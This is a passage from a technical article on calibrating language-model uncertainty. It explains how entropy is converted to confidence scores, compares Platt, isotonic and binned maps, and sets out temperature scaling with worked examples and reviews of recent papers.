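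The exponential score can't exceed the top probability of the same distribution, because entropy is an average of −ln *p* over the answers, and no answer has a smaller −ln *p* than the top one. Wang and colleagues' results seem to break this rule. On questions with one correct answer, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had an average semantic-entropy score of 60.8, while only 51.3% of its samples agreed with its main answer. This is probably because Wang and colleagues used the version of semantic entropy that counts likely answers twice, so the two figures come from different distributions.

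**Distance from the uniform distribution** is the normalised score before dividing by ln *k*. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which equals ln *k* − H when the reference is uniform. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when a small supervising model should intervene in a larger model's text. The supervisor only accepts or rejects a token, so *k* is always 2 and skipping the division doesn't change the ranking. If the number of options varied, the distance would favour questions with many options, because its maximum is higher there.

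**Rescaling to the observed range** uses the lowest and highest entropies in a reference set. One answer with unusually high entropy can stretch the range and raise every other score. Quantile scaling avoids this by using ranks. If 60% of the reference answers had a lower entropy, the score is 0.40. But if a domain serves as its own reference set, its average score is about 0.5 whether the model is right 90% of the time or 30%.

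### How the number of options moves the score

Suppose a model gives its top option a probability of 0.70 and spreads the rest evenly over the others.

| Options | Entropy (nats) | Normalised score | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 1.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

If the probabilities are calibrated, the model is right 70% of the time in all three cases, but the normalised score rises with the number of options while the exponential score falls. A rule such as "accept above 0.3" would therefore reject the two-option question under the normalised score and the twelve-option question under the exponential score.

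The normalised score reflects how far the model is from a blind guess. A probability of 0.70 is not much better than guessing between two options but far better than guessing among twelve, so it scores higher with twelve. If one domain has mostly yes-or-no questions and another mostly long lists of options, a difference in their average scores may come entirely from the format. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer usually wants to know how likely it is to be right, which the score does not measure.

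### Learning the conversion from marked answers

The formulas above use only the entropies. A learned map also uses questions with known answers, so its output can estimate how often answers with a given entropy are right.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b-aH)}}$$

The fit sets *a* and *b* to minimise log loss on whether each answer was right. If *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.7, an entropy of 0.80 becomes a score of 0.62, an entropy of 2.30 becomes 0.15, and an entropy of zero becomes 0.85. Among the fixed formulas, only quantile scaling can score zero entropy below 1, and only when there are ties. A score below 1 matters here because models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, which gives an entropy of zero.

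Other maps make no assumption about the shape of the curve. Here are 200 invented answers in four bins:

| Entropy | Answers | Accuracy (binned map) | Isotonic map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 50 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Above 1.5 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

A binned map replaces each entropy with the accuracy of the answers in its bin. Here it scores answers with an entropy of 1.2 higher than those with 0.8, which may be an accident of the sample. Isotonic regression prevents the score from rising with entropy. When a group of answers is more accurate than the neighbouring group with lower entropy, it merges the two and scores the merged group by its overall accuracy. In practice it starts from individual answers instead of bins.

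*LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software toolkit for uncertainty measures, reports trials of linear and quantile rescaling in a demonstration app. The final app instead uses a binned map, which takes the average quality of the answers in each bin as the confidence score. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, note that binning can change the ranking of the answers unpredictably. They propose a variant of isotonic regression that keeps the original order by joining the steps with sloping lines. Their maps also work for tasks such as translation, where quality is a matter of degree and the score estimates that quality rather than the chance of being right.

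Learning a map from entropy to score requires answers marked correct or incorrect, and more flexible maps need more of them. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026), Platt scaling needed about 20 marked answers per group of questions, and isotonic regression needed about 80 to reach a similar standard. Changing the temperature changes the entropies, so the map then needs refitting.

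Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use the output of a learned map as a training target. They sample several answers, turn each into a vector that represents its meaning, and build a matrix of the similarities between the vectors. They then compute the entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. With ten completely dissimilar answers, each eigenvalue is 0.1 and the entropy is ln 10. This method avoids deciding whether two answers belong in the same group. Finally, they use Platt scaling to turn the entropy into a probability of being wrong, and reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to state that probability itself, without sampling several answers.

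On trivia questions like those in the training set, the trained model's stated uncertainty had an ECE of 7.2%, compared with 42.0% before training and 15.7% for a version trained directly on whether its answers were right. That version was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.815. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training, the ECEs were 3.2% and 33.3%, with almost equal AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.669. The ECE of 3.2% is impressive, but the AUROC of 0.667 means the scores are only modestly good at picking out individual errors.

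### Why the score is not the chance of being right

It may seem that a fixed formula would give the chance of being right if only the model's probabilities were calibrated. It wouldn't. Take two four-option distributions:

- 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10;
- 0.60, 0.244, 0.156 and 0.

Two answer distributions can both have an entropy of 0.94 nats even though, with calibrated probabilities, the top answer is right 70% of the time in one case and 60% in the other. Every conversion from entropy gives them the same score. If the two cases were equally common, a learned map could give both a score of 0.65, which would be calibrated on average but would not distinguish between them.

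The mismatch can be larger for a single sampled answer, because semantic entropy is computed for the question as a whole. The exponential score is 0.45 whether the user sees the answer 20, which has a share of 0.7, or the answer 64, which has a share of 0.1. The raw confidence for a particular answer should therefore be its group's share, with the entropy reported separately. The share is only a rough estimate, since seven out of ten samples is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93.

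Entropy does limit how often a calibrated model can be right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, relates entropy to the error rate ε:

$$H \le -\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\ln(k-1)$$

The right-hand side is the highest entropy possible when the top answer has a probability of 1 − ε, which occurs when the other options share the rest equally. If the entropy is 0.94 and there are four options, ε must be at least 0.30. In the other direction, the top probability is never below $e^{-H}$, which is 0.39 here. Combining this with a simpler, looser form of Fano's inequality gives

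$$e^{-H} \le P(\text{correct}) \le 1-\frac{H-\ln 2}{\ln k}$$

The exponential score is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy of a calibrated model. The upper limit on accuracy is the normalised score plus ln 2/ln *k*. With twelve options and a top probability of 0.70, the lower and upper limits are 0.26 and 0.74. With two options, the upper limit is never below 1, so the full inequality is needed.

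When a perfectly calibrated model chooses among four options with an entropy of 0.94, its top answer has a probability between 0.45 and 0.70 of being correct. The normalised score of 0.32 and the exponential score of 0.39 both fall below this range, so reading them as probabilities would make the model look underconfident. These limits don't apply to a miscalibrated model, which can have an entropy of zero and be wrong every time.

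Entropy equals the expected log loss if the whole distribution is calibrated, meaning that among questions with the same probabilities, each option is correct at a rate equal to its probability. In the insulin example, the log loss would be 0.265 if pancreas were correct, 1.765 for liver, 3.265 for kidney and 3.765 for spleen. Weighting these by the model's probabilities gives 0.717, which is the entropy. The mean entropy of a calibrated model therefore predicts its mean log loss before anyone marks the answers. If the predicted loss is 0.72 and the actual loss is 1.10, the model was overconfident. The two averages can agree even if the model is miscalibrated, because errors in different domains can cancel. Fitting a temperature also makes them agree on the questions used for fitting.

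In *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models*, Gruber, Walha and colleagues (2026) prove such an equivalence between entropy and expected loss for entropies based on eigenvalues. They apply the temperature to the eigenvalues instead of the logits and report that the language models they tested were systematically overconfident.

### Two confidence scores from one model

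Khan and Misri show what happens when software reports normalised entropy as "confidence". They tested Laya, a small model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. Laya returns both the top probability and the normalised entropy score. Its "confidence" field holds the entropy score, except on yes-or-no questions, where both fields hold the same number.

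On 1,040 questions with more than two options, the model was right 68.8% of the time. Its mean top probability was 0.718 and its mean entropy score was 0.469. When each score was treated as the probability of being right, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.072 for the top probability and 0.307 for the entropy score.

The two scores ranked the answers almost equally well. Khan and Misri measured ranking by accepting answers from most to least confident and averaging the error rate over every stopping point. This average was 0.187 for the top probability and 0.197 for the entropy score, where lower is better. The two scores therefore differed mainly in calibration.

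| Question type | Questions | Accuracy | Mean top probability | Mean entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.687 | 0.633 | 0.299 |
| Choice, 11 or more options | 270 | 0.722 | 0.947 | 0.943 |
| Rating, 3 to 5 levels | 89 | 0.584 | 0.667 | 0.336 |

Accuracy on the two kinds of choice question differed by only 3.5 points, but the mean entropy scores differed by 0.64. Accepting answers with an entropy score above 0.9 would mostly select questions with long lists, where the model was badly overconfident. The top probability has the same problem to a lesser degree, with a gap of 0.31, and its overall ECE is low partly because errors cancel between groups.

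The comparison covers one model, and a language model wrote and labelled all the questions. The exact ECEs may differ for other models, but the dependence on the number of options will remain because it follows from the formula.

### When entropy is the better choice

For a fixed list of options with one correct answer, the top probability is usually the better confidence score because it is simpler and, once calibrated, estimates the chance that the chosen answer is correct. Entropy is more useful when the alternatives matter too. In the first section, two distributions both had a top probability of 0.6, but one had an effective number of answers of 2.0 and the other 3.0. Only the entropy shows that a reviewer who has to check the alternatives has more work in the second case.

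For long free-text answers, the probability of one exact wording is weak evidence of whether the content is right. Vashurin and colleagues compared confidence measures on seven sets of questions, translations and summaries, using two open models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. They report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves as the least confident outputs are removed. It is 0 for random removal and 1 for removal in the best possible order.

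| Output length (characters) | Whole-answer probability | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

The probability of the whole answer did better than semantic entropy on very short outputs, but worse from about 25 characters up. Mean token entropy did worse than the whole-answer probability at every length. Longer outputs also came from different tasks, so length may not be the only cause of the change.

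Semantic entropy's advantage here may come from comparing several answers rather than from the entropy formula. Averaging the similarity between sampled answers, without computing any entropy, worked as well as semantic entropy on the shortest outputs and better on all the others. The top share would use the same samples, so it is worth testing before choosing entropy.

### Comparing measures that have no common scale

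ECE only works with scores between 0 and 1, so it can't be used on raw entropy. AUROC can, but every answer must be labelled right or wrong. When quality is a matter of degree, such as word overlap with a reference answer, someone has to choose a cut-off for counting an answer as right. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this choice can change how confidence measures rank. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the negative log-probability of the answer looked worse than other measures with a cut-off below 0.2 and best with one above 0.8.

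They propose rank-calibration instead, which asks only that answers with lower uncertainty be better on average. Let *r*(*u*) be the average quality of answers with uncertainty *u*. A measure is rank-calibrated if, for every *u*,

$$P(U \le u) = P(r(U) \ge r(u))$$

For example, answers at the boundary of the least uncertain 10% should also be at the boundary of the best 10% in expected quality. The rank-calibration error is the average absolute difference between an answer's rank in uncertainty and its rank in expected quality. To estimate it, one divides the answers into bins of equal size and compares each bin's two ranks.

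In the invented table of 200 answers, the outer bins are in the right places and the middle two are swapped. For each middle bin, the share of other bins with lower uncertainty differs by one third from the share with higher accuracy. The error is (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4 = 0.17. Only the order of the accuracies counts, so the error would be the same if the middle bins had accuracies of 0.60 and 0.61. Small samples can therefore produce a large error by chance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator still lacks a thorough statistical analysis.

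Huang and colleagues prove that, when answers are simply right or wrong, a strictly decreasing map can convert an uncertainty measure into calibrated confidence if and only if the measure is rank-calibrated. That map gives the accuracy at each level of uncertainty. If accuracy rises and falls as entropy increases, no choice of *a* and *b* in Platt scaling will produce calibrated confidence. Binning can, because it allows the order of the answers to change. For GPT-3.5 on SQuAD, binning cut the rank-calibration error of semantic entropy from 0.100 to 0.037, with answer quality measured by word overlap.

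A score can have a low rank-calibration error and a high ECE, or the reverse. For example, a score unrelated to accuracy has a rank-calibration error of 0.5, but its ECE can be close to zero if its values lie near the overall accuracy.

No measure came out best throughout. These are the rank-calibration errors for the chat version of Llama 2, again using word overlap and a sampling temperature of 1:

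| Question set | Semantic entropy | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.069 | 0.211 |
| SQuAD | 0.210 | 0.053 |
| TriviaQA | 0.051 | 0.022 |

The sampling temperature matters here too: lowering it to 0.6 reduced the error of semantic entropy on SQuAD from 0.210 to 0.127.

Vashurin and colleagues compare the prediction rejection ratio before and after the conversion to check that the ranking hasn't become worse. They also compute the mean squared difference between the converted score and the quality of the answer, which is the Brier score when answers are either right or wrong. A strictly decreasing formula leaves the rejection ratio unchanged, so at a fixed *k* the choice between the normalised and exponential scores can affect only the squared difference.

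## Fitting the temperature

The scores in the previous section are all calculated from the model's probabilities, so they are too high when those probabilities are overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities before the scores are calculated, and it takes very little computing once the model has answered the questions used for fitting.

### The fit step by step

1. **Collect marked answers.** Pick questions that played no part in the model's training, and run the model with the prompt it will have in use. Save the logit of every option, from before any sampling temperature, and note which option is correct.
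2. **Find the temperature with the lowest mean log loss** on these questions.
3. **Apply it.** Divide the logits of every new question by T and take the softmax.
4. **Recompute the entropy and the score** from the new probabilities. No formula converts the old entropy into the new one, because two distributions with the same entropy can respond differently to the same temperature.

For *n* questions, the quantity to minimise in the second step is

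$$L(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln\sum_k e^{z_{ik}/T} - \frac{z_{i,y_i}}{T}\right]$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the logit of option *k* on question *i*, and $y_i$ is the correct option.

Suppose every question has two options, the model's choice always leads by 3 logits, and that choice is right 80% of the time.

| T | Confidence | Mean log loss | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.649 | 0.191 |
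| 1.5 | 0.881 | 0.527 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.501 | 0.475 |
| 2.16 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2.5 | 0.769 | 0.503 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.513 | 0.582 |

The log loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.8, which requires 3/T = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, so T is 2.16.

A grid search like this is usually enough, since trying another temperature doesn't mean running the model again. Mattei and Loureiro show that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so there are no false minima to get stuck in. Newton's method takes fewer steps. It works with β = 1/T and repeats the update

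$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta - \frac{\text{mean of } \left(E[z]-z_y\right)}{\text{mean of } \mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

where E[*z*] and Var(*z*) are the mean and variance of a question's logits under the current probabilities, and $z_y$ is the logit of the correct option. In the example, starting from T = 2 gives 2.17 after one step and 2.16 after two. Starting from T = 1, however, gives β = −0.13, which is meaningless. The raw probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the variance is small and the step far too long. Bisection avoids this problem by repeatedly halving an interval known to contain the best value. The scikit-learn software library uses a similarly safe method due to Brent.

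Sometimes there is no best temperature. If the model got every question right, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit makes the model completely certain. A perfect score more likely means that the set was too small than that the model never errs. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the fit slightly. They also state that a single wrong answer guarantees a unique best temperature, but if the model in the example were right only 40% of the time, worse than guessing, the log loss would keep falling as T rose without limit.

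### Working from stored probabilities

Many services and log files keep only probabilities. Raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling, as in the first section, gives the same result as dividing the logits because

$$p_k^{1/T} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\left(\sum_j e^{z_j}\right)^{1/T}}$$

and the denominator, being the same for every option, cancels in the rescaling. For the insulin question at T = 2, the square roots of 0.767, 0.171, 0.038 and 0.023 are 0.876, 0.414, 0.195 and 0.152. Dividing by their total gives 0.535, 0.253, 0.119 and 0.093, the same probabilities as dividing the logits by 2.

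Rounding does little harm to probabilities of this size but a lot to very small ones. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.9990, 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001. A temperature of 2 should lower the top one to 0.951 and raise the entropy to 0.25 nats. A file with only two decimals contains 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 and 0.00, and no temperature changes these numbers, because zero to any positive power is zero.

Rounding can also spoil the fit. If the correct option has a stored probability of zero, the log loss is infinite at every temperature. Software often prevents this by replacing zero with a tiny number, but then the fitted temperature depends on that number. For example, if a model answers two-option questions with a logit gap of 7 (a confidence of 0.9991) and an accuracy of 90%, the right temperature is 3.19. With probabilities stored as 1.00 and 0.00, the fit gives 6.29 if the software replaces zero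 with 10⁻⁶, and 12.6 if it uses 10⁻¹². Applying 6.29 to the unrounded logits would lower the confidence to 0.75.

Saving logits or log-probabilities avoids all this. Rounding a log-probability to two decimals changes the probability by at most about 0.5%.

### How entropy responds to temperature

The rate at which entropy rises with temperature has a simple formula. Write *Z* for the sum of $e^{\beta z_k}$ over the options. Each probability is $e^{\beta z_k}/Z$, so the entropy is

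$$H = \ln Z - \beta E[z]$$

The derivative of ln *Z* with respect to β is E[*z*], and the derivative of E[*z*] is Var(*z*). The two E[*z*] terms cancel, which leaves dH/dβ = −β Var(*z*). Since β = 1/T, changing back to T gives

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

Entropy never falls as T rises, because a variance can't be negative. For the insulin question, the variance at T = 1 is 0.81, so raising T to 1.1 should add about 0.08 nats. Entropy actually rises from 0.717 to 0.793. At T = 2, the variance has roughly doubled to 1.65, but dividing it by T³ = 8 gives a rate of only 0.21 nats per unit of T.

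The data also determine the temperature more precisely when the variance is larger. The mean variance over the questions is the curvature of the log loss in β, so a larger variance means a sharper minimum.

A second fact explains why the last two columns of the table meet at T = 2.16. The log loss on one question is ln *Z* − β$z_y$. Subtracting the entropy gives

$$\text{log loss} - \text{entropy} = \beta\left(E[z] - z_y\right)$$

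The slope of the mean log loss in β is the mean of E[*z*] − $z_y$, which is zero at the minimum. Mean entropy therefore equals mean log loss on the fitting set at the best temperature. This equality is a handy test of whether the software has found the minimum, and it makes bisection easy because T needs to go up whenever the mean log loss is higher than the mean entropy. The equality isn't evidence of good calibration, because the fit forces the two averages to match.

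Temperature scaling also has a geometric interpretation. Of all the distributions with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one is closest to the model's original distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, provided that the original has a single top answer and gives no option a probability of zero. Mattei and Loureiro illustrate this with the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing the logits by about 2.7 raises the entropy to 0.9 nats with the smallest change to the distribution.

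### Temperature can change the order of the questions

Temperature scaling never changes which answer to a question ranks first, but with three or more options it can change which questions the model is most confident about. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a common error in stating that temperature scaling and Platt scaling "do not alter the confidence ranking of samples". The statement is true of Platt scaling with a positive slope, which applies one increasing function to one number.

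| Probabilities at T = 1 | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 0.5 | Entropy, T = 1 | Entropy, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 0.92 |

The first question has the higher top probability at T = 1, but the second does at T = 0.5. Sharpening barely raises the first question's top probability because its second most likely answer is almost as likely. Flattening can reorder questions too. If a model's raw top probabilities were those in the T = 0.5 column, a calibration temperature of 2 would produce those in the T = 1 column and reverse the order.

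Changing T can also reorder the questions by entropy, but at a different temperature. In this example, the first question has the lower entropy until T drops below about 0.32. With only two options, changing T cannot reorder questions by either measure, because both measures depend only on the gap between the two logits, and T divides every gap by the same amount.

AUROC and the list of answers sent for human checking can therefore both change after a fit, so discrimination needs measuring again.

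### What to minimise

In the two-option example, log loss, Brier score and ECE all lead to the same temperature, because one temperature can calibrate every answer. They lead to different temperatures when no single temperature can do this. For example, suppose half of the questions have a logit gap of 1 (a raw confidence of 0.731) and an accuracy of 70%, and the other half have a gap of 4 (a raw confidence of 0.982) and an accuracy of 85%.

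| Objective | Best T | Confidence (accuracy 0.70) | Confidence (accuracy 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 2.10 | 0.617 | 0.871 |
| Brier score | 1.89 | 0.630 | 0.893 |
| ECE, one bin for each half | 2.31 | 0.607 | 0.850 |
| ECE, a single bin | 1.73 | 0.640 | 0.910 |

At T = 2.10, the mean entropy and mean log loss are both 0.525, even though the first half is underconfident and the second half is overconfident.

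Log loss gives a higher temperature than the Brier score here because it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. ECE is the worst of the three to minimise, since the resulting temperature depends on how the bins are chosen. With a single bin, ECE is exactly zero at T = 1.73, although both halves are miscalibrated by about 6 points. ECE can also jump when a small change in T moves an answer into another bin, which makes the minimum harder to find.

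Using a single bin means choosing T so that the mean top probability equals the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro cite Clarté and colleagues in describing this as a competitive alternative to log loss. Their printed formula uses the probability of the correct answer instead of the top probability, which seems to be a slip. In the first example, that formula would require a confidence of 1 and so a temperature of zero.

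**Selective smoothing** is a loss that Lamb and colleagues take from Xie and colleagues (2024). When the model's top token is correct, the loss is the ordinary log loss weighted by 1 − α. When the top token is wrong, a term weighted by α pushes the probabilities of all tokens towards equality. This discourages confident errors, but the resulting confidence depends on α. With two options and 80% accuracy, the four values that Lamb and colleagues tried, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, lead to confidences of 0.99, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.79. Only an α of about 0.73 gives the correct 0.80. Choosing α therefore requires a second measure, and Lamb and colleagues used the Brier score on separate questions.

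### Where to apply the temperature

When the answer options are listed, the temperature divides the option logits, and the log loss is computed from the probability of the correct option. For free-text answers, the temperature can be applied in two other places.

Dividing the token logits by the temperature before sampling changes which answers the model writes. Sampling new answers for every temperature on a grid would take a lot of computation, so Lamb and colleagues fit the temperature to reference answers. They choose the temperature that minimises the model's loss when predicting each next token of the reference answer. They then sample answers at that temperature and group them by meaning. The fit calibrates next-token predictions, but it doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the meanings. The token loss also treats a correct answer worded differently from the reference as an error,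 which may push the temperature too high.

Applying the temperature to the group shares requires no new samples. For the amino-acid question, a temperature of 2 turns shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.02. But if all ten answers agree, their share stays 1 at any temperature, so this method can't reduce confidence in a mistake that the model repeats every time. A higher temperature on the token logits might produce other answers. Group shares also need a different log loss, because the correct answer may not be in any group. The simplest choice is to score the largest group's share against whether that group is right.

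### Fixed and fitted temperatures compared

Lamb and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of fixed and fitted temperatures for semantic confidence. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Ministral (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on questions from SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models answered the last two sets from memory. For each set, the researchers used about 60,000 questions for fitting, 2,000 for choosing the loss and its settings, and 2,000 for testing. Each model gave ten answers to each test question, and the final answer came from the group of answers with the highest confidence. The researchers ran the whole procedure four times.

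The two fixed temperatures were 1.0 and 0.5, but their labels in the results appear to be swapped. For Ministral on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature was 1.00 for five of the seven confidence measures. For four of those five, the calibration error at the fitted temperature is within 0.001 of the error in the row labelled 0.5, when it should match the row labelled 1.0. The row labelled 1.0 also has much larger errors on the two sets answered from memory, as one would expect if overconfident models had been sharpened further. If the labels are swapped, Qwen's entropy AUROC on TriviaQA is 0.833 at 1.0 and 0.755 at 0.5, although the results list them the other way round. The tables below use the swapped labels.

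Each of the seven measures gives every group a score, then rescales the scores to add up to 1. These are the results for Llama on Natural Questions, where calibration error means ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin:

| Score for a group | Fitted T | Calibration error, T = 1 | Calibration error, fitted T | AUROC, T = 1 | AUROC, fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 2.00 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 0.737 | 0.746 |
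| Sum of length-normalised probabilities | 2.00 | 0.156 | 0.087 | 0.741 | 0.810 |
| Mean of those probabilities | 1.47 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.741 | 0.759 |
| Number times their product | 1.47 | 0.093 | 0.057 | 0.732 | 0.730 |
| Number times product, all raised to a power | 1.71 | 0.093 | 0.056 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Number times product, only the product raised to a power | 1.71 | 0.135 | 0.036 | 0.739 | 0.709 |
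| Sum, reduced by the entropy within the group | 1.47 | 0.217 | 0.118 | 0.728 | 0.746 |

Fitting improved calibration for all seven, but not always discrimination. The measure with the lowest calibration error after fitting, 0.036, also had the largest fall in AUROC. (Lamb and colleagues say the last measure penalises groups whose answers have different probabilities. The formula does the opposite, since entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal.)

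For the sum of length-normalised probabilities, the results across all models and question sets were:

| Questions | Model | Fitted T | Calibration error, T = 1 | Calibration error, fitted T | AUROC, T = 1 | AUROC, fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 1.63 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.832 | 0.849 |
| | Qwen | 2.07 | 0.159 | 0.066 | 0.831 | 0.870 |
| | Ministral | 1.18 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
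| Natural Questions | Llama | 2.00 | 0.156 | 0.087 | 0.741 | 0.810 |
| | Qwen | 2.41 | 0.318 | 0.084 | 0.747 | 0.799 |
| | Ministral | 1.70 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.780 | 0.798 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 1.38 | 0.065 | 0.086 | 0.737 | 0.773 |
| | Qwen | 2.20 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.654 | 0.702 |
| | Ministral | 1.09 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

AUROC rose in all nine cases. Calibration improved a lot where it had been poor, but it got worse for all three models on SQuAD, where they were right about 95% of the time and had little overconfidence to correct. The abstract's claim that temperature scaling "consistently improves semantic calibration" is therefore too strong. For Llama on SQuAD, the Brier score also worsened, from 0.055 at T = 1 to 0.065. It makes sense to include T = 1 among the candidate temperatures and keep it unless the fitted value does better on separate questions.

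Part of the gain in AUROC may come from changes in the answers rather than better confidence scores, because a new sampling temperature changes the groups and can therefore change which answer counts as final. Lamb and colleagues also measured the AUROC of entropy for Qwen with the final answer fixed as the model's most likely text. On TriviaQA and SQuAD, the fitted temperature still gave a higher AUROC than T = 1 for all seven measures. On Natural Questions, it gave a lower AUROC for five of the seven. For example, the sum of length-normalised probabilities scored 0.737 at the fitted temperature and 0.745 at T = 1.

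They also varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for Llama on Natural Questions. Calibration improved up to about ten samples but only slightly after that, while AUROC hardly changed. Fitting the temperature helped at every sample size.

### One temperature or one for each token

A model may be overconfident about names and well calibrated about punctuation, so a single temperature may not suit every token. Adaptive temperature scaling, which Xie and colleagues proposed in the same 2024 paper as selective smoothing, gives each token its own temperature. A small extra network with millions of parameters predicts the next token's temperature from the model's internal activations.

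In Lamb and colleagues' tests, this did worse than a single temperature. With group confidence based on the number of answers, these were the calibration errors:

| Questions and model | Single temperature | Adaptive temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.080 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA, Ministral | 0.064 | 0.152 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.057 | 0.149 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 0.155 | 0.315 |

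They argue that the extra network mainly learns good temperatures for function words, punctuation and other filler. Most tokens are filler, so this is the easiest way to lower the average token loss, but it does little to indicate whether the answer is right. A single temperature can't treat filler separately. As evidence, they report that adaptive scaling often reached a training loss near zero but gave worse confidence scores than the single temperature, which had a higher training loss.

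This shows overfitting but doesn't directly show that filler caused it. The near-zero loss is consistent with that explanation, though. If the correct token doesn't rank first, its probability can't exceed one half at any temperature, so its log loss is at least 0.693. An average log loss near zero therefore requires the model's top token to be right almost everywhere. That is plausible for filler but not for the answers to Natural Questions, where the best of the three models was right 42.5% of the time.

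Lamb and colleagues also tested a token-level form of Platt scaling, with a separate multiplier and shift for every token in the vocabulary. Unlike a temperature, this can change which token ranks first. They argue that this is risky, because the shifts might favour a common word over the one that carries the answer. The Llama and Qwen results are weak evidence either way, because they were close to those at T = 1. With group confidence based on the number of answers, Qwen's calibration error on Natural Questions was 0.314 with Platt scaling and 0.319 without it. The parameters may have barely moved from their starting values, since the learning rate was a tenth of the one used for the single temperature. For Ministral, Platt scaling raised the same error from 0.062 to 0.109 on TriviaQA and from 0.087 to 0.112 on Natural Questions. This is consistent with their argument, but it doesn't show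 that changes in token order were the cause.

### Other corrections

Platt scaling and isotonic regression can also adjust the finished confidence score, as in the previous section. They can correct errors that a temperature can't, but they return one number per answer instead of a new distribution, so their output can't be used to compute a corrected entropy.

Hao and colleagues apply Platt scaling to generated answers, using the average logit of the generated tokens instead of the entropy. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, this roughly halved the ECE on held-out questions, from 0.183 to 0.090, which is still a sizeable error. The average logit is also a fragile input, because adding the same amount to every logit changes this score but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

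For questions with listed options, matrix scaling replaces the temperature with a full table of multipliers and a shift for each option. It can correct a bias toward option A, for instance, but it has many more parameters to fit and can change the model's answers. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a single temperature is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the top answer. A more flexible method that preserves the top answer must therefore be nonlinear, such as a network that computes a temperature for each question.

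Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, change the model itself. Their method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and shift, and adjusts these together with the model's weights in a bilevel optimisation, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another:

- The inner level trains the weights to lower the log loss on marked questions, given the current temperatures and shifts.
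- The outer level changes the temperatures and shifts to raise the entropy of the predictions on separate questions, without using their answers.

Solving this exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. CALM uses a few ordinary training steps to estimate how far the weights are from their best values, then updates everything together to raise the entropy and bring the weights closer to those values.

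High entropy isn't the same as good calibration, and nothing in the outer objective tells the method when confidence has reached the right level. The inner training holds it back, and Jin and colleagues also chose the training settings by looking for the lowest ECE, which does require marked answers. They designed CALM mainly to carry over to new domains. When the fitting and test questions came from the same mix of multiple-choice sets, ordinary temperature scaling had the lower ECE on all four models:

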